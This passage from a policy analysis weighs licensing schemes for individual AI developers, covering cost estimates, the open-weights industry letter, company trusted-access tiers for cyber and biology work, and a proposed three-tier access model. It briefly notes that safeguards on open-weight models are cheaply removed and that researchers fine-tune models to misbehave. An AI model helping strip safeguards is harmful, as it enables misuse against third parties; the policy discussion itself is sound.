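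These measures can limit a state's own agencies and towns, but they can't block a federal license, because federal law overrides state law. A later legislature can also easily repeal an ordinary statute like Montana's.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression, scientific research and the freedom to run a business, but lets governments limit these rights by law if the limits are proportionate. The European Convention on Human Rights explicitly allows countries to license broadcasters and cinemas. A licensing system would therefore face a weaker presumption against it than in the United States. However, the AI Act is meant to give the whole EU one set of rules, so a member country that created its own license for developers could breach EU law.

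### What a license would cost

The most obvious cost is applicants' time. Suppose 500,000 people each spent 10 hours studying for a license that lasted ten years. At $30 an hour, their time would be worth

500,000 × 10 × $30 = $150 million,

or $15 million a year. This leaves out the cost of running the exams and the value of whatever people would have made if the test hadn't put them off. A company can spread the cost of compliance over many products, whereas a hobbyist who wants to build one model has to spend all 10 hours on it.

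A license to train models could also make it harder for people to learn. New drivers and rocket fliers can practice before they qualify, and people who teach themselves AI at home would need a similar way to practice, such as an exemption for small models.

Safety research would need an exemption too. Researchers learned much of what they know about emergent misalignment by deliberately fine-tuning models to behave badly. Without an exemption, a rule against weakening safeguards could stop outside researchers from studying the problem it was meant to reduce.

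Such rules might benefit large companies. Law professor Farahany cites another expert's warning that limits on open weights could help companies that sell access to closed models.

### The open-weights letter

Many technology companies nevertheless oppose restrictions on open models. On July 24, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive shared an industry letter with 25 signers, according to ComplexDiscovery. The list later grew to more than 250 organizations. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) reports that Nvidia organized the letter and that OpenAI and Google signed it within days, but Anthropic did not.

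Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the company's copy of the letter, argues that open models lower costs, increase competition, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and let outsiders examine them for flaws. The signers ask the government to help startups and researchers get computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models." They admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that altered versions are hard to trace.

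Many signers would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, Hugging Face hosts the models, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups that build on them. Their interests overlap with hobbyists' but aren't the same. The letter mentions startups, universities and hospitals, but not people working alone at home. A license that applied only to individuals would cost most of the signers very little.

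The letter also claims that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, a newsletter post, answers that equal access is a bad outcome because attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish fixing their software, so defenders need better models than attackers have, at least for a while. This is an argument for delaying the release of powerful base models, but licensing the people who later modify them would do little to delay that release.

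### Safe harbors and exemptions

A safe harbor protects people from legal liability if they meet certain conditions. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes one for large AI companies. They could cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law if they agreed to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The safe harbor would not cover hobbyists, though they would get newer American base models.

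In 2024, Shayne Longpre and other researchers asked AI companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test their models for safety in good faith. A licensing law could include a similar promise from the government, though officials would have to decide who was acting in good faith.

Open-source developers have also won changes to laws written for large companies. A 2025 California law required providers of operating systems to ask users' ages and pass an age range on to apps. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, explains that this made sense for Apple or Microsoft but not for volunteers whose systems may have no central accounts. After developers complained, legislators revised the wording to exclude providers who let anyone copy, share and modify their software. Colorado took a similar approach.

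Slater concludes that a person's duties should match what they know and control, and warns that many open-source projects lack the legal expertise to ask for such changes. Unorganized hobbyists would probably find it even harder. California's solution also wouldn't transfer well to AI models, because an exemption for everyone who shares freely would include people who publish models for making deepfakes, since they usually let anyone download and modify their models.

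### The cost of doing nothing

Leaving hobbyists alone also does harm, mostly to other people. A woman whose classmate makes a deepfake of her gains nothing from his freedom to train models. Hospitals and small companies are harmed when someone uses an open model to break into their networks.

Whether a license is worth its cost depends on how much of this harm it would prevent. Suppose models altered by individuals cause $1 billion of damage a year, and a tenth of that is accidental. If a license prevented 16 percent of the accidental damage, as graduated driver licensing seems to do for crashes at age 16, and none of the rest, it would save

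$1 billion × 0.1 × 0.16 = $16 million a year.

That is barely more than the $15 million worth of applicants' time. The result would look much better if the license also hindered deliberate misuse, or if it covered only the few thousand people working on the riskiest models.

These figures are invented, because nobody seems to know how much damage individuals' models cause. The expert Farahany cites suggests collecting reports of actual harm, as American regulators do for medicines. A few years of such reports would give legislators a better basis for deciding whether to require a license, and give courts some of the evidence they are likely to ask for.

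## Which forms of graded permission could suit individuals?

The closest thing to a graded AI license in 2026 is trusted access, which is run by companies rather than governments. Anthropic and OpenAI vet users who want help with work that public models refuse. Neither company gives an exam, and individuals can normally reach only the lowest tier.

### Trusted access for cybersecurity

The skills that help a security team fix a software flaw also help an attacker exploit it. Anthropic therefore runs filters on its public models that block most cybersecurity work and loosens them for vetted users, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). In October 2026 the company replaced its single level of vetted access with three tiers. OpenAI's program began in February with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying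 New Models*. OpenAI introduced its Blue and Red tiers in August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and on OpenAI's guide to its program, Daybreak.

| Company | Tier | Work it opens | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Defense | Analyzing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals |
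| Anthropic | Red Team | Authorized break-in tests, writing attack code | Organizations, up to 75 users |
| Anthropic | Specialized | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, up to 25 users |
| OpenAI | Blue | Analyzing malware, responding to attacks, checking fixes | Organizations and individuals |
| OpenAI | Red | Advanced security tests, research on new flaws | Organizations |

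An individual who applies to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Applicants also describe their work and accept the program's terms. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, Sebastian van de Meer (2026) describes going through the process on the day a filter first interrupted his work. Applicants give up some privacy, as Anthropic may store the ID scan, a photo or video, and measurements of the user's face, according to Techzine.

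OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, and it checks their government ID and the health of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must also sign in with a physical security key. In return, they get fewer refusals from some models, but OpenAI's newest ones, including GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards for Blue users. Anthropic includes Mythos 5.2, its most capable model for cybersecurity, in every tier.

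These checks establish who the applicants are and what they say they do, but show little about their skill. Anthropic accepts some private certificates, such as OSCP, whose exam has candidates break into practice machines, but only as part of an organization's case for Red Team Access. A security researcher who holds the certificate but works alone stays in the lowest tier, whereas a radio amateur can reach the top license class by passing tests.

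### Refusals and lost access

Neither company seems to publish how many people it turns down. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons Anthropic might refuse an organization, including work that isn't mainly defensive, an identity Anthropic can't confirm, and a risk that someone could compel the organization to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, spy agencies or police. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

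OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a refusal or explain the checks behind it, according to the company's troubleshooting page. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes being turned away after passing the ID check. Anthropic had approved the same person at once. The researcher suspected a software bug, and one complaint can't show how common such cases are. But OpenAI has acknowledged a technical error in its verification process. It then removed access from the affected individual accounts and told their holders to apply again, without promising approval.

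A government that licensed developers this way would probably have to give reasons for its decisions and allow appeals. The companies have more freedom. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Anthropic can see such activity because the models run on servers it can monitor, and it generally keeps program users' data for this purpose. It can also apply different safeguards to the same model for different users, as it does with Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up both abilities, so trusted access cannot control a hobbyist who alters a downloaded model at home.

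### Trusted access for biology

Amateurs have even less chance of getting access to restricted biology capabilities. Applicants using OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* must prove that they belong to an organization and that their research fits its mission. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions with service agreements. OpenAI also requires organizational approval before developers can connect their software to GPT-Rosalind, its specialized biology model.

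Anthropic said in August 2026 that its Fable models would keep blocking professional biology questions. It had already enrolled the first participants in a separate program for life scientists, developed with the US government, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life science researchers to apply but describes the accepted users as "vetted organizations," so an amateur with a home laboratory would probably not qualify.

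An institution can also provide financial backing that a personal test can't. OpenAI requires biology customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours and to cover other people's claims if someone uses their access in breach of the terms. A university can usually do both, while a hobbyist could report misuse but probably couldn't pay a large claim.

### Toh and Jain's three tiers

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) argue that public bodies rather than developers should decide who gets access to AI. They would put every AI model, and every agent built on one, into one of three tiers.

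| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning | Education and training | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| 2. Exploration | Research and development | Users who meet identity and use rules, which tighten as capability rises | Open or restricted |
| 3. Frontier | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organizations, with full records | Not publicly downloadable |

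An evaluator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on four axes:

- Capability covers training compute, benchmark scores and tests for dangerous abilities. Compute can set only a minimum, and the danger tests should matter most at the boundary between Tiers 2 and 3.
- Autonomy has five levels of its own. A system at level 0 only answers prompts, while one at level 4 can acquire resources or start other agents. Levels 3 and 4 push a system toward Tier 3.
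- Domain consequence raises the rating of systems for fields such as biological design, aviation and finance.
- Usage and safety covers the declared purpose and the evidence of safe behavior, including whether safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning.

The highest rating on any axis decides the tier:

T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_domain, T_usage).

Suppose a small protein-design model gets ratings of 1, 1, 3 and 2. It goes into Tier 3, though its average rating is 1.75. A developer therefore can't offset a dangerous subject with low ratings elsewhere.

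The rule also makes the system sensitive to mistakes. If an evaluator had a 10 percent chance of rating a harmless system too high on each axis, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of placing it in too high a tier would be

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 percent.

Toh and Jain describe three ways to assign tiers. Developers could do it themselves, which is fast but leaves nobody checking them. Legislators could set thresholds, which carry authority but are slow to change. Toh and Jain prefer the third, in which independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, assign tiers and an international standards body publishes the criteria.

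The plan grades systems and their users, so it isn't a license to train, but it would still affect hobbyists by determining which models they could download. A system with removable safeguards would get the narrowest access its tier allows, or move up a tier until its developer supplied better evidence. Since people can cheaply remove the safeguards of most current open-weight models, a strict evaluator might move many of the best ones into Tier 3, where no member of the public could download them.

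Autonomy is also hard to rate for a downloaded model, because the same weights can power a simple chatbot or an agent that works for days, depending on the software a hobbyist adds. No axis clearly covers serious harm to one person. An image model made to humiliate a classmate has modest abilities and no autonomy, and it falls outside the high-consequence fields on Toh and Jain's list.

Toh and Jain acknowledge that their plan would concentrate power, that weights leak, and that some developers would publish regardless. They give no numerical boundaries between tiers, and they haven't tested the plan on real systems.

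### Four designs and four cases

A government that wanted to regulate individual developers more directly could choose among four designs:

1. A tested license to train. A person must pass an exam before training or altering a model, and a harder one to work on the strongest base models or on hazardous biology.
2. Registration on publishing. Private work needs no permission, but anyone who publishes a model above a capability line must give an authority their name and describe the model.
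3. Club-style certification. A private body tests developers. Model repositories and cloud companies ask for its certificate, as rocket motor dealers do.
4. License by rule with liability. Anyone may train and publish under a short list of rules, such as a ban on modeling a real person without consent. People who break the rules must pay for the harm they cause.

The first case is a student who trains a 200-million-parameter language model from scratch. The second is a hobbyist who fine-tunes a leading open-weight model and keeps the result private. The third is someone who publishes an image model of a real person without that person's consent. The fourth is an amateur who adapts an open biology model at home and may share it.

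No country seems to have tried any of these designs on AI developers. In the table, E marks a judgment based on evidence about AI models or the people who share them, and I marks an inference.

| Case | Design | What it would require | Would it prevent harm? | Whom it would burden for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | License to train | Basic exam | No, there is little to prevent (I) | Nearly every student (I) |
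| Student | Registration | Nothing | No (I) | Nobody (I) |
| Student | Certification | A certificate to upload or to rent chips | No (I) | Students who share or rent (I) |
| Student | License by rule | Following the rules | No (I) | Almost nobody (I) |
| Private fine-tuning | License to train | Advanced exam | Some accidents (I), but little misuse, since home training is hard to detect (E) | Careful hobbyists (I) |
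| Private fine-tuning | Registration | Nothing | No (I) | Nobody (I) |
| Private fine-tuning | Certification | Nothing at home, a certificate to rent chips | Some accidents among renters (I) | Careful renters (I) |
| Private fine-tuning | License by rule | Following the rules | A little, through fear of lawsuits (I) | Few people (I) |
| Image model | License to train | Basic exam | Hardly any, since training takes minutes at home (E) | Everyone else who trains image models (I) |
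| Image model | Registration | Probably nothing | No (I) | Nobody, unless the line drops (I) |
| Image model | Certification | A certificate tied to a real name | Some, on sites that check (I) | Artists whose subjects consent (I) |
| Image model | License by rule | The subject's consent | Some, if victims can find the maker (I) | Few people (I) |
| Biology model | License to train | Advanced exam on biological safety | Some accidents (I), but few deliberate attacks (I) | Amateurs with harmless projects (I) |
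| Biology model | Registration | A name and description, if the line covers biology | Little, since harm needs no publication (I) | Amateurs who share harmless models (I) |
| Biology model | Certification | A certificate to upload or to rent chips | Some accidents (I) | Amateurs with harmless projects (I) |
| Biology model | License by rule | Following safety rules | Little, since nobody could pay for an outbreak (I) | Few people (I) |

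### The student and the private hobbyist

The student's model can write passable sentences and do little else, so an exam would mostly delay someone who is trying to learn. An exemption for small language models would avoid that delay, but it shouldn't extend to every small model, because a biology model can be tiny. The seven open-source biology models that Anthropic sped up using Mythos 5.1 ranged from 6 million to 40 billion weights.

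An exam would help the private hobbyist more, because a preparatory course could teach people to check a fine-tuned model for accidental changes in behavior. But nobody seems to have measured whether such a course changes what hobbyists do. The driving studies don't answer that question either, because graduated licensing appears to work mainly by reducing how much teenagers drive.

A hobbyist would also gain little from the license. Security researchers show Anthropic their ID because they get a more useful model, and radio amateurs who pass the General exam can use more of the shortwave bands. But someone who has already downloaded a model's weights can use all of its abilities without a license, so regulators would have to rely on threats of punishment that they could seldom carry out.

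A certificate could offer more if it gave holders access to new models. Toh and Jain suggest restricted downloads for some research models, where users identify themselves before receiving the weights. A repository could let certified individuals download these models without asking them to name an employer. That might attract careful developers, but they could still pass the weights to someone without a certificate.

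Registration on publishing would leave both people alone and take up much less time than an exam. Suppose 1 percent of the roughly 2,500 models uploaded each day were above the line, and each took ten minutes to register. The whole scheme would take developers about

2,500 × 365 × 0.01 × 10 / 60 ≈ 1,500 hours a year.

By comparison, the exam in the earlier estimate would take applicants a total of about 500,000 hours a year. Registration would prevent little harm by itself, but the authority would know whom to contact when a published model caused trouble.

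### The image model

The evidence is strongest for models that generate images of real people. Makers of deepfakes already break the rules of the sites that host their models, and they can train a new model at home in minutes, so they could ignore a training license requirement just as easily.

Registration would probably not cover these models either. They only add one person's face to an ordinary image generator, so a capability threshold high enough to exempt most hobbyists would likely exempt the people who make these models. Lowering the threshold for all image models would require registration from people who train on their own drawings or vacation photographs.

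Certification looks more useful here because it would connect an upload to a real name. Many people who would post a deepfake model anonymously might hesitate if they had to identify themselves to the site. However, an ID check would have the same effect without a test. Some makers would move to places that don't check identity, such as dark-web forums.

A license by rule addresses the harm most directly, since it asks about consent and ignores the size of the model. Its weakness is that many offenders have little money. The amount a maker can expect to lose is roughly

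chance of having to pay × the smaller of the award and the maker's assets.

If victims win in 2 percent of cases and the court awards $100,000, a wealthy maker can expect to lose $2,000, but a maker who owns only $5,000 can expect to lose $100. Criminal penalties don't depend on what the offender owns, so they would probably deter makers with few assets better than lawsuits.

### The biology model

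An amateur biologist might want a license because the companies' programs give people without an institution almost no way to qualify. An exam on biological safety could show that the applicant knows which experiments are dangerous, but not that they have good intentions. It also wouldn't replace the supervision a laboratory provides, so a company might reasonably decide that the license isn't enough.

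Training base models without biological threat material, as in the filtering experiment described earlier, would make it harder for amateurs to build something dangerous, though perhaps not for persistent ones. A license requirement would mostly slow down people who obey it.

Liability is the least suitable form for individual developers. A person who helped start an outbreak could cause billions of dollars of damage and would be able to pay for almost none of it. Compulsory insurance might help, but insurers would have to price an event with no claims history, and high premiums would also drive out amateurs working on harmless projects.

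Controlling access to the most dangerous base models and data looks more promising than any of the four designs. A publisher could withhold a model trained on virus genomes from public download and let individuals apply for access with an ID, a safety certificate and a description of the project. Amateurs could still adapt ordinary biology models without applying. This would work only for models that nobody has yet published.
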